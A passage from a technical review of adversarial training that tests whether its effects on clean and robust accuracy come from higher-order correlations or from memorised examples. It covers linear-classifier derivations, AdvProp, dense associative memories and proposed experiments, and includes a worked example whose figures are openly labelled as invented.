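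This seems to contradict Xu and colleagues, whose networks fitted almost all atypical training images. The results may differ because those networks fitted their training data more completely. Their clean training accuracy exceeded 99%, while that of Sanyal and colleagues' networks was 97.23% at an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.25 and 86.03% at a budget of 1. Test accuracy in Sanyal and colleagues' experiments fell by almost the same amount as training accuracy, so the gap between them, which estimates the average memorisation score, stayed between 4.4 and 4.8 points at every budget, including zero. Adversarial training therefore did not greatly reduce how much their networks memorised on average, even if they missed particular rare images.

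The benefit of fitting rare examples doesn't explain why adversarial training *raises* clean accuracy on some tasks, because standard networks fit those examples too. The pruning experiments also all used photographs, and their training sets were much larger than the small tabular ones on which Flek and colleagues found gains.

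## Gains that fit neither explanation, or both

Adversarial training can raise robust accuracy even when there is nothing to memorise and no higher-order correlation to learn. The simplest case is a linear classifier, where we can calculate exactly what the training does.

### The attack as a penalty on the weights

A linear classifier computes a score $w^\top x+b$ and answers with its sign. With labels $y=\pm1$, the margin $y(w^\top x+b)$ is positive when the answer is right, and the usual losses fall as the margin grows. An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of $\varepsilon$ can change feature $i$ by any $\delta_i$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which changes the margin by $y\,w_i\delta_i$. The most harmful choice is $\delta_i=-\varepsilon\,y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which lowers the margin by $\varepsilon|w_i|$. The attacker can do this to every feature at once, so

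$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} y\big(w^\top(x+\delta)+b\big)=y(w^\top x+b)-\varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which gives the logistic formula of Goodfellow and colleagues. If a feature has mean $\mu_i$ in class $+1$ and $-\mu_i$ in class $-1$, each unit of weight on it adds $\mu_i$ to the average margin, but the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$. Using a feature with $\mu_i$ below $\varepsilon$ therefore reduces the average worst-case margin.

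### A Gaussian example

Suppose there are two equally common classes and 101 features, which are independent within each class and have a variance of 1. The first feature has a mean of $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other. The other hundred have means of $\pm0.1$. The attacker's budget is 0.2.

For any weights $w$ (and $b=0$), the margin of a random input has a normal distribution with mean $w^\top\mu$ and standard deviation $\|w\|_2$. Robust accuracy is therefore

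$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{w^\top\mu-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\|w\|_2}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $t$. Setting $\varepsilon=0$ gives clean accuracy.

With unlimited data, standard training of a logistic regression gives weights $w_i=2\mu_i$, so it uses every feature in proportion to its mean. Adversarial training gives $w_i=2\max(\mu_i-\varepsilon,\,0)$, which is 1.6 for the first feature and zero for the rest.

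| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training, all 101 features | $\Phi(1.41)=92.1\%$ | $\Phi(-0.14)=44.4\%$ |
| Adversarial training, first feature only | $\Phi(1)=84.1\%$ | $\Phi(0.8)=78.8\%$ |

No classifier could have a robust accuracy above 78.8%. The attacker can move each weak feature by 0.1 towards zero, which makes its distribution the same in both classes, and can move the first feature by 0.2, which leaves its class means at $\pm0.8$. The best possible accuracy on the resulting inputs is $\Phi(0.8)$.

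Adversarial training thus raises robust accuracy by 34 points and lowers clean accuracy by 8. Memorisation contributes nothing to the gain, because with unlimited data the classifier would be the same without any particular example. Correlations contribute nothing either, because the features are independent within each class. They correlate weakly when the classes are pooled, but only because each feature depends on the label. If anything, adversarial training makes the classifier combine fewer features, using one instead of 101. The gain comes from dropping features that an attacker can reverse, as in the work on robust and non-robust features.

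The gain also depends on the norm. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, the penalty would be $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$, which shrinks all the weights by the same factor as long as $\varepsilon$ is below 1.41. Adversarial training would then give the same answers as standard training on every input, so there would be no gain from the same data.

### Weight decay

If adversarial training of a linear classifier amounts to a penalty on its weights, an explicit penalty might have the same effect. Weight decay adds such a penalty to the loss, usually a multiple of $\|w\|_2^2$ and sometimes of $\|w\|_1$. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) compares the two methods geometrically. A linear classifier's score is its weight norm multiplied by the input's distance from the decision boundary. Adversarial training moves every training example a distance $\varepsilon$ towards the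 wrong side of the boundary, whereas weight decay leaves the examples in place and limits the weight norm.

In the Gaussian example, squared $\ell_2$ decay shrinks all the weights in proportion, so robust accuracy stays at 44.4% however strong the decay is. But $\ell_1$ decay can reproduce the gain completely. Adding $\lambda\|w\|_1$ to the logistic loss on *unaltered* data, with $0.05 \le \lambda < 0.5$, removes the hundred weak features and keeps the first. The classifier then has 78.8% robust accuracy without training on any adversarial examples.

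The two penalties differ in that one is inside the loss and the other is outside it. Goodfellow and colleagues considered it an advantage that the penalty inside the loss fades as the classifier becomes confident. Galloway and colleagues reply that it doesn't fade at the perturbation budgets people use, because the classifier is then too rarely both confident and correct under attack.

The experiment tested both methods on distinguishing handwritten 3s from 7s with logistic regression. The attack was FGSM with a budget of 0.25.

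| Training method | Clean error | Error under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (result of Goodfellow and colleagues) | 1.6% | 99% |
| $\ell_2$ weight decay | about 4% | 64% |
| $\ell_1$ weight decay | about 4% | 43% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | about 4% | about 29% |

$\ell_1$ decay alone reduced the error under FGSM to 25% when the penalty was about ten times as strong. So on real images, too, a linear classifier can get as much robustness from a penalty as from training on adversarial examples.

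However, that robustness is narrow. Setting about 20 of the 784 pixels was enough to defeat the adversarially trained classifier, while the standard one withstood this attack. Similarly, in the Gaussian example, if an attacker can change a single feature by up to 2, the classifier that depends only on the first feature gets 15.9% of inputs right, compared with 50% for the one that uses every feature.

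Galloway and colleagues conclude that weight decay is the sounder method, but this does not carry over easily to deep networks. There, to a first approximation, an $\ell_2$ attack lowers the probability of the correct class by

$$\varepsilon\,\big\|\nabla_x\,p_y(x)\big\|_2$$

so adversarial training discourages sensitivity to the input around each training example. The size of the weights controls this only loosely. In a network with rectified linear units and no constant offsets or normalisation, halving every weight in all $l$ layers divides the output scores by $2^l$ and changes none of the answers. *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2022) accordingly uses weight decay alongside adversarial training, to reduce robust overfitting, and not as a substitute for it.

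### When clean and robust accuracy must conflict

The eight points of clean accuracy lost in the Gaussian example were unavoidable for a classifier with the best robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues prove a general limit for a similar distribution. Their first feature equals the label $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The other $d$ features are Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small but $d$ is large enough for their average to identify the class almost perfectly. If the $\ell_\infty$ budget is at least $2\eta$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

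$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For example, if $p=0.95$, the first feature points to the wrong class in 5% of ordinary inputs, and only the weak features point to the right one. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes mistakes on only 1% of inputs, so it must follow the weak features in at least four fifths of the cases where the features conflict.

Now let the attacker shift every weak feature by $2\eta$, which makes the weak features look exactly as they would in the opposite class. The 95% of inputs whose first feature was right have now become conflicting cases, and this time the weak features are wrong. The classifier still follows them at least four fifths of the time, so it gets at most $0.95\times20\%=19\%$ of all inputs right. (Mistakes on the remaining 5% would use up the same allowance of errors and gain less.)

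Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier produces one that uses only the first feature, with 95% clean and 95% robust accuracy. Standard training produces one with more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. These results assume unlimited data, so memorisation cannot explain them.

On MNIST, standard training on only those pixels that correlate relatively well with the label also made a linear classifier robust, without adversarial training. Adding more weakly correlated pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robust accuracy. This is good evidence that, for linear classifiers, the choice of features explains the gain.

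The limit disappears if the robust feature is always right ($p=1$), because one classifier can then have perfect clean and robust accuracy. Adversarial training can still lower clean accuracy if data are limited. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* constructs a problem in which the same predictor is best for clean and robust accuracy, but adversarial training needs more examples than standard training to reach high clean accuracy. The loss is convex, so gradient descent can't get stuck at a poor solution and the difference must come from the data.

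### When few examples make adversarial training harmful

Clarysse and colleagues use a linear model to explain how adversarial training can lower robust accuracy on small training sets, as it did on subsets of CIFAR-10. The first feature is $r/2$ in one class and $-r/2$ in the other. The other $d-1$ features are Gaussian noise, and they outnumber the $n$ training examples. In this model, the directed attack changes only the first feature, by up to $\varepsilon$.

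The first feature alone gives a perfect classifier. But with so few examples, the noise features also happen to separate the training set, and training to the largest possible margin uses both. Clarysse and colleagues show that the weights on the signal and on the noise are in the ratio

$$\Big(\frac r2-\varepsilon\Big):\tilde\gamma$$

where $\tilde\gamma$ is the margin that the noise features achieve on their own. The attack moves every training example closer to the boundary along the first feature, which makes that feature look less useful, while the noise looks as useful as before.

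In one simulated setting, $d$ is 1,000, $n$ is 50, $r$ is 12 and the noise variance is 1, which makes $\tilde\gamma$ about 4.4. If the attacker's budget is 4.5, standard training gives the signal a weight of 6 for every 4.4 on the noise, and robust accuracy is about 98%. Adversarial training with the same budget lowers the signal's weight to 1.5, and robust accuracy falls to about 70%.

The weights on the noise depend entirely on which examples were in the training set, so this is a form of memorisation. Standard training memorises too, but adversarial training roughly quadruples the classifier's reliance on what it has memorised relative to the signal. The result is the opposite of what the memorisation explanation predicts.

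Clarysse and colleagues also experimented with photographs of water birds and land birds pasted onto random backgrounds. An attacker could darken or brighten the bird, or blur it as if it were moving. With 20 training images, adversarial training made the networks slightly less likely to change their answer under attack, but it increased clean error by more, so robust accuracy fell. Adversarial training began to help against lighting changes at around 200 images and already helped against blurring with 50. Stopping training early didn't prevent the harm, and searching more exactly for the most damaging alteration of each training image increased it.

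This result is specific to directed attacks. In the later version of their paper, Clarysse and colleagues report that adversarial training against ordinary $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ perturbations raises robust accuracy even with few training examples. For small training sets, they suggest avoiding attacks that remove much of the information about the class.

RDSA is an attack of that kind when it redraws every feature. It could do so on the Higgs task, where it mostly lowered performance. But the linear theorem doesn't cover shuffled features, and other methods of adding data also did badly on that task.

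### Higher clean accuracy on photographs

The linear models explain losses in clean accuracy more readily than gains. The best-known gain on a large image collection comes from AdvProp, Xie and colleagues' method of training on a mix of clean and adversarial ImageNet photographs. That gain depends on a detail of the network that is not part of either main explanation.

AdvProp keeps separate batch-normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial images because statistics from a mixed batch suit neither. In each training step, it alters a batch of clean images to fool the network, with the network using the adversarial statistics. It then computes the loss on the clean batch with the clean statistics and on the altered batch with the adversarial statistics, and adjusts the shared weights to lower the sum. At test time, it discards the adversarial statistics.

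The table shows the change in clean accuracy compared with standard training. The ResNets are listed from smallest to largest. EfficientNet-B7 was the strongest ImageNet network trained without extra data when Xie and colleagues began.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Mixed training, one set of statistics | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | −2.0 | +0.8 |
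| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.5% | +0.6 | +0.7 |

For the ResNets, the second set of statistics turns a loss in accuracy into a gain, although the photographs, labels and type of attack are the same. Neither the correlations in the altered images nor the examples the network stores can explain this change alone. For EfficientNet-B7, the second set hardly matters. Xie and colleagues used a smaller perturbation budget than earlier work that had found only losses, and they suggest that large networks can handle both kinds of image with one set. But ResNet-200 is also large and still lost accuracy with one set, so size can't be the whole explanation.

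Xie and colleagues took networks trained with AdvProp and classified clean photographs using the normalisation statistics for adversarial images instead of those for clean ones. Accuracy fell from 85.2% to 83.3% for EfficientNet-B7, and from 77.1% to 73.7% for the smallest EfficientNet. Nearly all of the weights were the same in both conditions, so a substantial part of the clean accuracy usually lost in adversarial training may come from mismatched normalisation rather than from what the network has learned.

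Xie and colleagues think of AdvProp's adversarial images as additional data that prevent overfitting. On that view AdvProp would reduce memorisation, but they did not measure how much their networks memorised. Larger networks gained more and did best with stronger attacks, as one would expect from a regulariser. On EfficientNet-B7, ordinary data augmentation (a learned set of rotations, shears and similar changes) improved on a basic training recipe by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9, and the two together by 1.2.

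Another result points towards the correlation explanation. AdvProp raised the accuracy of EfficientNet-B7 from 21.8% to 26.6% on images whose textures had been replaced, leaving mainly the shapes. Recognising a shape requires relating distant parts of an image, so the network may have learned to use more such relations. But it may only have come to rely less on texture, which would help on these images even if it had learned no new relations. Accuracy also rose from 37.7% to 44.7% on unaltered photographs chosen for their difficulty, which does not clearly favour either explanation.

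The gain also requires a lot of computing. With a five-step attack, each update needs five gradients to alter the images and two more to train on both batches, about seven times the work of a standard update. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) found that cutting AdvProp to 15 passes through the data, to match the computing used in standard training, severely reduced its accuracy. The paper therefore redesigns the method to produce adversarial images with less computing. So AdvProp's advantage over standard training comes partly from extra computing, although 15 passes may be too few for a network to learn the clean photographs. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, lists other gains in clean performance, including for networks trained partly on unlabelled images and for tasks that combine images with text. These make it less likely that the gain is specific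 to one network family.

### Networks in which the two explanations meet

The correlation and memorisation explanations need not be alternatives. In networks called dense associative memories, a single setting increases both the order of the interactions and the storage of whole patterns. These networks descend from the Hopfield network, a model of how a memory can be recalled from a damaged version of it.

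A Hopfield network has $N$ units, each $+1$ or $-1$, and assigns an energy to every combination $\sigma$ of their values. For stored patterns $\xi^1,\dots,\xi^K$, the energy is, up to a constant factor,

$$E(\sigma)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^K\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i^\mu\sigma_i\Big)^2$$

The inner sum is the overlap between the current state and a stored pattern, so states close to a stored pattern have low energy. To recall a pattern, the network starts from a damaged copy and flips units whenever this lowers the energy. Thériault's doctoral thesis *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (academic year 2024/2025) compares the process to a ball that rolls down a mountain and settles in a valley. The network can recall up to about $0.14N$ random patterns, beyond which the valleys interfere with one another.

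A dense associative memory replaces the square with a higher power:

$$E(\sigma)=-\sum_{\mu=1}^K F_n\Big(\sum_{i=1}^N\xi_i^\mu\sigma_i\Big),\qquad F_n(z)=\begin{cases}z^n & z\ge0\\ 0 & z<0\end{cases}$$

Expanding the square gives products of two units, $\sigma_i\sigma_j$, while expanding the $n$th power gives products of up to $n$ units. Therefore $n$ is the order of the interactions, and it seems to be the kind of quantity the correlation explanation is about.

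Raising $n$ also changes what the network stores. Suppose an image's overlap with one pattern is 12.5% larger than its overlap with another. The closer pattern then contributes 1.27 times as much to the energy at $n=2$ and 34 times as much at $n=30$. At low $n$, many patterns contribute to each decision, so each can be a fragment that several classes share. At high $n$, the few closest patterns determine the decision, so each has to resemble a complete example of its class.

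In *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, Krotov and Hopfield (2017) trained such networks to classify MNIST digits with $n$ set to 2, 3, 20 and 30. Each network learned 2,000 patterns by gradient descent from random starting values. As $n$ increased, the patterns changed from features to recognisable prototypes of digits, while error on clean images stayed between 1.4% and 1.8%.

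For each test image and each network, they altered the image in small steps towards the network's second-ranked class until just after its classification changed. At $n=2$ or 3, the result looked like the original digit with some speckle. At $n=30$, it looked like a blend of two digits, and a person might well be unsure how to read it. The network with $n=30$ also correctly classified 97% of the images that fooled the networks with $n=2$ and $n=3$.

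A simple case shows why prototypes help. Suppose a classifier stores one prototype for each of two classes and chooses the class whose prototype overlaps more with the input. Each prototype has 784 pixels, all $\pm1$, and the two differ in 392 of them. To change the class of an image identical to one prototype, an attacker must flip more than half of those 392 pixels, or move all 392 more than halfway to the other value. By then the image is about equally similar to both prototypes.

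A high power in the energy function doesn't prove that a network uses higher-order correlations in the data. In this case, the power $n$ doesn't affect the comparison of two positive overlaps, so the classifier is the same at $n=2$ and $n=30$. It is also linear, with weights equal to the difference between the prototypes. The power may affect robustness mainly by leading training to prototypes. Krotov and Hopfield also tried ordinary networks with powers in place of their usual activation functions. These were more robust than standard networks but less robust than dense associative memories, so the power alone isn't sufficient.

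Strictly speaking, prototypes aren't memorised examples either. Krotov and Hopfield stress that each one is a constructed pattern, not a copy of a training image, and 2,000 patterns could not include copies of all 60,000 MNIST training images. Nobody measured how much the networks' answers depended on particular examples.

The evidence for robustness is also limited. Krotov and Hopfield judged the altered images by eye and did not report robust accuracy at a fixed perturbation budget. *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024) points out that their networks with high $n$ resisted images made to fool networks with low $n$, but not images made to fool the high-$n$ networks themselves.

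### When storing examples makes a network robust

Thériault and Tantari (2024) study the change from features to prototypes mathematically in *Dense Hopfield networks in the teacher-student setting*. A "teacher" network generates noisy examples from one hidden pattern, and a "student" network must recover the pattern from those examples alone. Units in both networks interact $p$ at a time, where $p$ plays the role of $n$.

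When noise is low, the examples cluster around the hidden pattern, and the student can succeed by aligning itself with them, even if there are very few. When noise is high, no single example noticeably resembles the pattern, so the student has to combine weak evidence from a number of examples that grows as $N^{p-1}$. Thériault and Tantari identify the low-noise and high-noise regimes with Krotov and Hopfield's prototypes and features, respectively, and argue that their own model explains why the prototype regime is the robust one.

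Retrieving examples in this way does not necessarily count as memorisation under Feldman's definition. If 11 examples each match the hidden pattern in 90% of places, with independent errors, taking the majority value at each place recovers more than 99.9% of the pattern. Any ten of them also recover more than 99.9%, with ties broken at random, so removing any one example barely changes the student's answer even though that answer is built from training examples.

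Thériault and Tantari also derive a formula for the student's robustness when its interactions are higher-order than the teacher's. Such a student tolerates a lot of noise, and they relate this to the tendency of neural networks with more parameters to be more robust. Because the teacher's interactions are lower-order, the student's extra robustness is unlikely to come from discovering higher-order interactions in the data.

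*Algorithmic Analysis of Dense Associative Memory* (2026) studies a different kind of adversarial robustness in these networks, where an adversary flips units while the network is recalling a stored pattern. With 500 units, 1,250 stored patterns and a starting overlap of 0.6, its formula predicts that recall succeeds until the adversary flips about 28.5% of the units in each round. A network could withstand this attack and still be easy to fool as a classifier.

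Dense associative memories show that a network can have high-order interactions, store whole patterns and resist some attacks at the same time. Evidence for one explanation is therefore not necessarily evidence against the other. But these networks were trained without adversarial examples and are robust because of their design, so they don't explain why adversarial training works. Krotov and Hopfield proposed training them on a mixture of clean and adversarial images and expected both robustness and clean accuracy to improve, but left the experiment to future work.

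## Experiments that would tell the explanations apart

Most experiments so far changed several things at once or measured only the adversarially trained network. A more informative experiment would measure how much better that network does than a standard one, then change one suspected cause and see whether the difference changes.

### Defining the gain

For a training set $D$ and a score $A$, the gain averaged over $S$ random seeds is

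$$G_A(D)=\frac1S\sum_{s=1}^{S}\Big[A(\text{adversarial},D,s)-A(\text{standard},D,s)\Big]$$

A seed fixes the initial weights and the order of the examples. As before, both networks have the same architecture and the same original examples, but the experimenter should also tune each with equal effort. The clean and robust gains should be reported separately because they often have opposite signs. The clean gain is usually negative on CIFAR-10, so explaining why adversarial training improves clean performance requires a task on which it does, such as the jet task of Flek and colleagues.

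Both methods need equal tuning because the measured gain from adversarial training depends on network size. Goodfellow and colleagues reported that it reduced clean MNIST error from 0.94% to 0.84% in a network with 240 units per layer. With 1,600 units per layer, the error was 1.14% after standard training and averaged 0.78% over five runs of adversarial training. The gain is therefore 0.10 points for the smaller network, 0.36 for the larger one, and 0.16 when each method uses its better network. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so a gain of 0.10 points is ten images. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* addresses part of this problem in its simulations by choosing the best regularisation strength separately for each method and training set size.

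The number of weight updates should also match. For the reduced digit task, Flek and colleagues list 100 passes over 11,200 examples in batches of 200, which makes 5,600 updates. They used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.000003, and Adam typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate per update. A weight could therefore move by only about 0.017 over the whole run, so the network may not have finished learning.

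If the number of passes stayed the same, doubling the training set also doubled the number of updates, which could raise the score by itself. The extra updates can't explain why RDSA did better than CTGAN on the digits, since CTGAN's generated rows add just as many. But they could inflate RDSA's gain over a network trained with no added data.

### Five tests and their predictions

The table shows how the gain should behave in five tests. The last column covers other causes, such as a penalty that makes the network less sensitive to small changes.

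| Test | If higher-order correlations produce the gain | If memorised examples produce it | If neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate data with statistics only up to order $k$ | Small up to $k=2$, larger from $k=3$ | Small on any surrogate without rare kinds of input | Already large at $k=1$ or $2$ |
| A class signal planted at a chosen order | Larger at third order and above | Near zero at every order, if test inputs don't resemble training inputs | Similar at every order, if the signals are equally hard to attack |
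| Removing the most memorised examples | Falls no more than after random removal | Falls more than after random removal | Falls no more than after random removal |
| Fresh data, with no repeats | As large or larger | Smaller | Depends on the amount of data |
| Different kinds of altered input | Larger for shuffles that break higher-order relations than for noise | Larger when altered inputs still resemble their originals | Similar for any change of equal size |

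### Surrogate data of increasing order

The experimenter replaces each class with synthetic inputs that keep its statistics up to order $k$, trains both networks on them, and tests both on new inputs made the same way. For $k=1$, the experimenter samples each feature independently from its marginal distribution within the class. For $k=2$, the inputs come from a Gaussian with the class's means and covariances. For $k=3$, one could use a sampler by Belrose and colleagues, which adjusts a finite set of synthetic inputs by gradient descent until their low-order statistics match the real ones, while keeping the set otherwise as random as possible.

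This test is practical for small physics tables but not for photographs, because the number of third-order moments grows quickly with the number of features. Eight features have 120 distinct third-order moments, and the 87 jet features have 113,564. The 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 photograph have about 4.8 billion, far too many to estimate from 50,000 images. For photographs, the experimenter would have to use image generators for the higher orders, as Refinetti and colleagues did.

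Adversarial training will probably improve robust accuracy somewhat even at $k=1$, because it can help when the features are independent within each class. But if nearly all of the gain on real data appears before $k=3$, higher-order correlations can't be the main cause.

The opposite result, a gain only on real data, would be harder to interpret because the gain could come from either the higher-order correlations or the rare kinds of input. A class with one large cluster and many small ones isn't Gaussian, so a Gaussian surrogate removes both.

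Nobody seems to have run this test with adversarially trained networks. The closest work is *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), which tested networks on photographs with high or low spatial frequencies removed and on photographs restyled to look like paintings. But filtering out fine detail changes the correlations between pairs of pixels as well as the higher-order ones, so we can't tell from the network's response which of them it was using.

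### A signal of known order

Synthetic data let the experimenter choose which statistic determines the class. In an extension of the parity example, each input has 53 features, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The label is the product of the first $k$ features, and the rest are irrelevant coin flips. The class depends on a single feature at $k=1$, a pairwise correlation at $k=2$, and a third-order correlation at $k=3$.

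As in the original parity example, changes of up to 0.5 per feature don't alter the right answer, and memorising examples helps little. A classifier could therefore reach 100% robust accuracy at every order, and memorisation would be an unlikely cause of any gain.

Using existing datasets for these experiments takes more care. *Decomposing neural networks as mappings of correlation functions* (2022) constructs two classes with the same means and covariances but different third-order statistics. Each class consists of two Gaussian clusters, one with three times the weight of the other. The third cumulant of the first feature is $+0.75$ in one class and $-0.75$ in the other. Because this is a difference in the skewness of a single feature, a network could solve the task without using any relation among three features.

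The spiked cumulant model of Székely and colleagues spreads its signal over many features, but the signal is fragile. With $d$ features, an $\ell_\infty$ attack with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift an input along the hidden direction by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Inputs form two humps along that direction, centred at about $\pm0.95$. With 400 features, a budget of 0.05 gives a shift of 1, enough to move an input from the centre of either hump to the midpoint between them. If a signal of the same strength is in the covariance instead, the inputs have a standard deviation of about 3.3 along that direction, and the same shift does much less damage. An experimenter who used the same budget for both signals could mistake this difference in fragility for an effect of the order of the correlations.

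The other main confound is the amount of data. Networks needed about $d$ examples to learn the covariance signal and about $d^2$ to learn the higher-order one. With a training set of fixed size, the higher-order task might therefore show no gain because neither network had learned it. One remedy is to choose the training set size for each order so that standard training reaches, say, 90% clean accuracy.

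*Learning Beyond the Gaussian Data* (2026) uses a data model in which one class is Gaussian noise and the other has higher cumulants that can be controlled. The trained network is also tested on a second set, which replaces the non-Gaussian class with a Gaussian that has the same means and covariances. The accuracy lost on this second set indicates how much the network relies on higher-order statistics. If adversarial training increases that reliance, the adversarially trained network should lose more accuracy than the standard one. This comparison would be a new experiment, because Székely and colleagues did not use adversarial training and neither the 2022 nor the 2026 design depends on it.

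### Removing memorised examples

The third test applies Feldman's leave-one-out score to adversarially trained networks. A few hundred networks trained on random subsets, as in LiRA, are enough to estimate it for every example. The next step is to remove the examples with the highest robust scores from the full training set, and separately an equal number of random ones. Both the adversarial and the standard network then train again on each reduced set. The quantity of interest is

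$$\Delta=G(\text{random examples removed})-G(\text{memorised examples removed})$$

The memorisation explanation predicts a positive $\Delta$.

In standard training, removing memorised examples lowers accuracy more than removing the same number of random ones. Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang showed this for images in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), and *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) found the same for text. On one sentiment-classification task, removing the most memorised 30% of examples lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%.

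A similar drop in an adversarially trained network wouldn't by itself support the memorisation explanation, because the standard network might lose just as much. The effects can also differ, since Xu and colleagues report that atypical images harmed accuracy on typical ones in adversarial training but not in standard training. The experimenter therefore has to retrain both networks.

Nobody seems to have run the full test on adversarially trained networks, and *Effective Data Pruning through Score Extrapolation* (2025) describes pruning in adversarial training as relatively underexplored. Kaufmann, Zhao and colleagues (2022) came close in *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning*, where they removed CIFAR-10 images early in training, by loss or at random, and measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack. Removing a random 20% lowered robust accuracy from 44.59% to 39.63%. Removing the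 same number of images by highest loss did only slightly worse than removing them at random, and it mainly affected clean accuracy.

That small difference is in the direction the memorisation explanation predicts, but loss is a crude substitute for the score. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) found a rank correlation of only 0.50 between loss and the score on CIFAR-100 training images. The difference also conflicts with the results of Lee and colleagues, whose networks became more robust without hard images. However, Lee and colleagues removed the images much later in training and had no random control in their main comparison.

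Luo and Li also tried to reduce memorisation during adversarial training, by penalising the variance of the loss across each batch.

| Training method on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training images identified at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.34% | 35.96% | 20.29% |
| PGD with penalty | 80.10% | 35.03% | 12.39% |
| TRADES | 80.76% | 44.36% | 12.07% |
| TRADES with penalty | 80.78% | 42.86% | 8.47% |

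Robust accuracy fell by 0.9 and 1.5 points as leakage fell, so memorisation may contribute a little to the robust gain, but most of the gain remained. The penalty is also a strange way to reduce memorisation, because it *increases* the pressure to fit images with above-average loss and relaxes it on the others. It may therefore have lowered robust accuracy for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

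Their experiment could greatly reduce the computation needed for the full test. For each adversarial training method, they trained 128 networks. Each image was in the training sets of 64 of them and absent from the other 64. These networks are enough to calculate robust memorisation scores with a standard error of at most about 0.09 per image. Luo and Li instead took their memorisation scores from earlier work with standard networks.

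*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) shows that an attacker can manipulate memorisation scores by altering inputs, and identifies conditions under which the scores are inherently fragile. This is one more reason to calculate them under the same attack that the training uses. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) found that when 10% of examples had wrong labels, those examples influenced networks with batch normalisation much more strongly than networks without it. If two networks differ in their normalisation, as they do in some forms of adversarial training, that alone may explain a difference in memorisation.

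#### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose an experimenter removes 5,000 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and trains ten networks of each kind on each training set. For the control, each seed draws a new random set of 5,000 images. The figures below are invented percentages, and the number after ± is the standard deviation over the ten seeds.

| Training set (invented results) | Clean accuracy, adversarial and standard | Clean gain | Robust accuracy, adversarial and standard | Robust gain |
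|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 84.0 ± 0.3, 95.0 ± 0.1 | −11.0 | 48.0 ± 0.4, 0.0 | 48.0 |
| Without 5,000 random images | 83.2 ± 0.3, 94.6 ± 0.1 | −11.4 | 47.1 ± 0.4, 0.0 | 47.1 |
| Without the 5,000 most memorised | 81.7 ± 0.3, 93.0 ± 0.1 | −11.3 | 47.9 ± 0.5, 0.0 | 47.9 |

For robust accuracy, $\Delta$ is $47.1-47.9=-0.8$. Its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2+0.5^2}{10}}\approx0.20$$

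which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −1.2 to −0.4. The whole interval is below zero, so in this invented case memorising these images reduces the robust gain. With only three seeds and the same standard deviations, the interval would run from about −1.8 to +0.2, and the experiment would settle nothing.

Removing memorised images instead of random ones lowers clean accuracy by an extra 1.5 points in the adversarially trained network and an extra 1.6 points in the standard network. $\Delta$ is therefore −0.1, with an interval from about −0.4 to +0.2, so the experiment detects no effect on the clean gain. The standard networks are necessary because the adversarially trained network's loss alone could wrongly suggest that memorisation explains the effect of adversarial training on clean accuracy.

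The invented standard deviations are realistic for CIFAR-10, where Luo and Li's ranged from 0.13 to 0.59. Standard deviations can be much larger on MNIST. Kaufmann and colleagues report that robust accuracy there increased by 0.06 points after they removed 60% of the data, chosen by loss. The standard deviations over 30 networks were more than seven points, so the standard error of that difference is about two points.

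### Fresh data without repeats

The fourth test compares the gain from adversarial training when a network trains on each example only once with the gain when it trains many times on a small set. The experimenter should also check that training on each example only once has reduced memorisation, for instance by comparing the network's accuracy on examples it has just trained on with its accuracy on new ones.

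The data for adversarial training without repeated images already exist. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (2020) describes CIFAR-5m, a set of six million images generated by a diffusion model, with five million for training. One pass through those five million covers as many images as 100 passes through CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy peaked after about 100 passes in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, so a network could train for that long without repeating an image. Nobody seems to have published an adversarial training run that uses fresh images to test memorisation.

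A large gain on fresh data, with little sign of memorisation, would be strong evidence against the memorisation explanation. A smaller gain would be less conclusive, because reducing repeats requires either more distinct examples or fewer updates, and either could change the gain for reasons other than memorisation. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (2020) proves that the amount of data alone can change the clean gain, even on Gaussian data. The gap between the robust and the standard classifier always widens as the training set grows under a strong attack, but under a weak one it widens up to some size and then shrinks.

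The generator behind CIFAR-5m may have memorised some real photographs, and the images it produces also differ from real ones. A large network trained on 50,000 of these images misclassified 8.8% of real test photographs, compared with 3.2% after training on real photographs. The test would be cleaner in particle physics, where physicists can simulate new collisions from theory without training a generator on a fixed set of examples.

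### Different ways of altering the inputs

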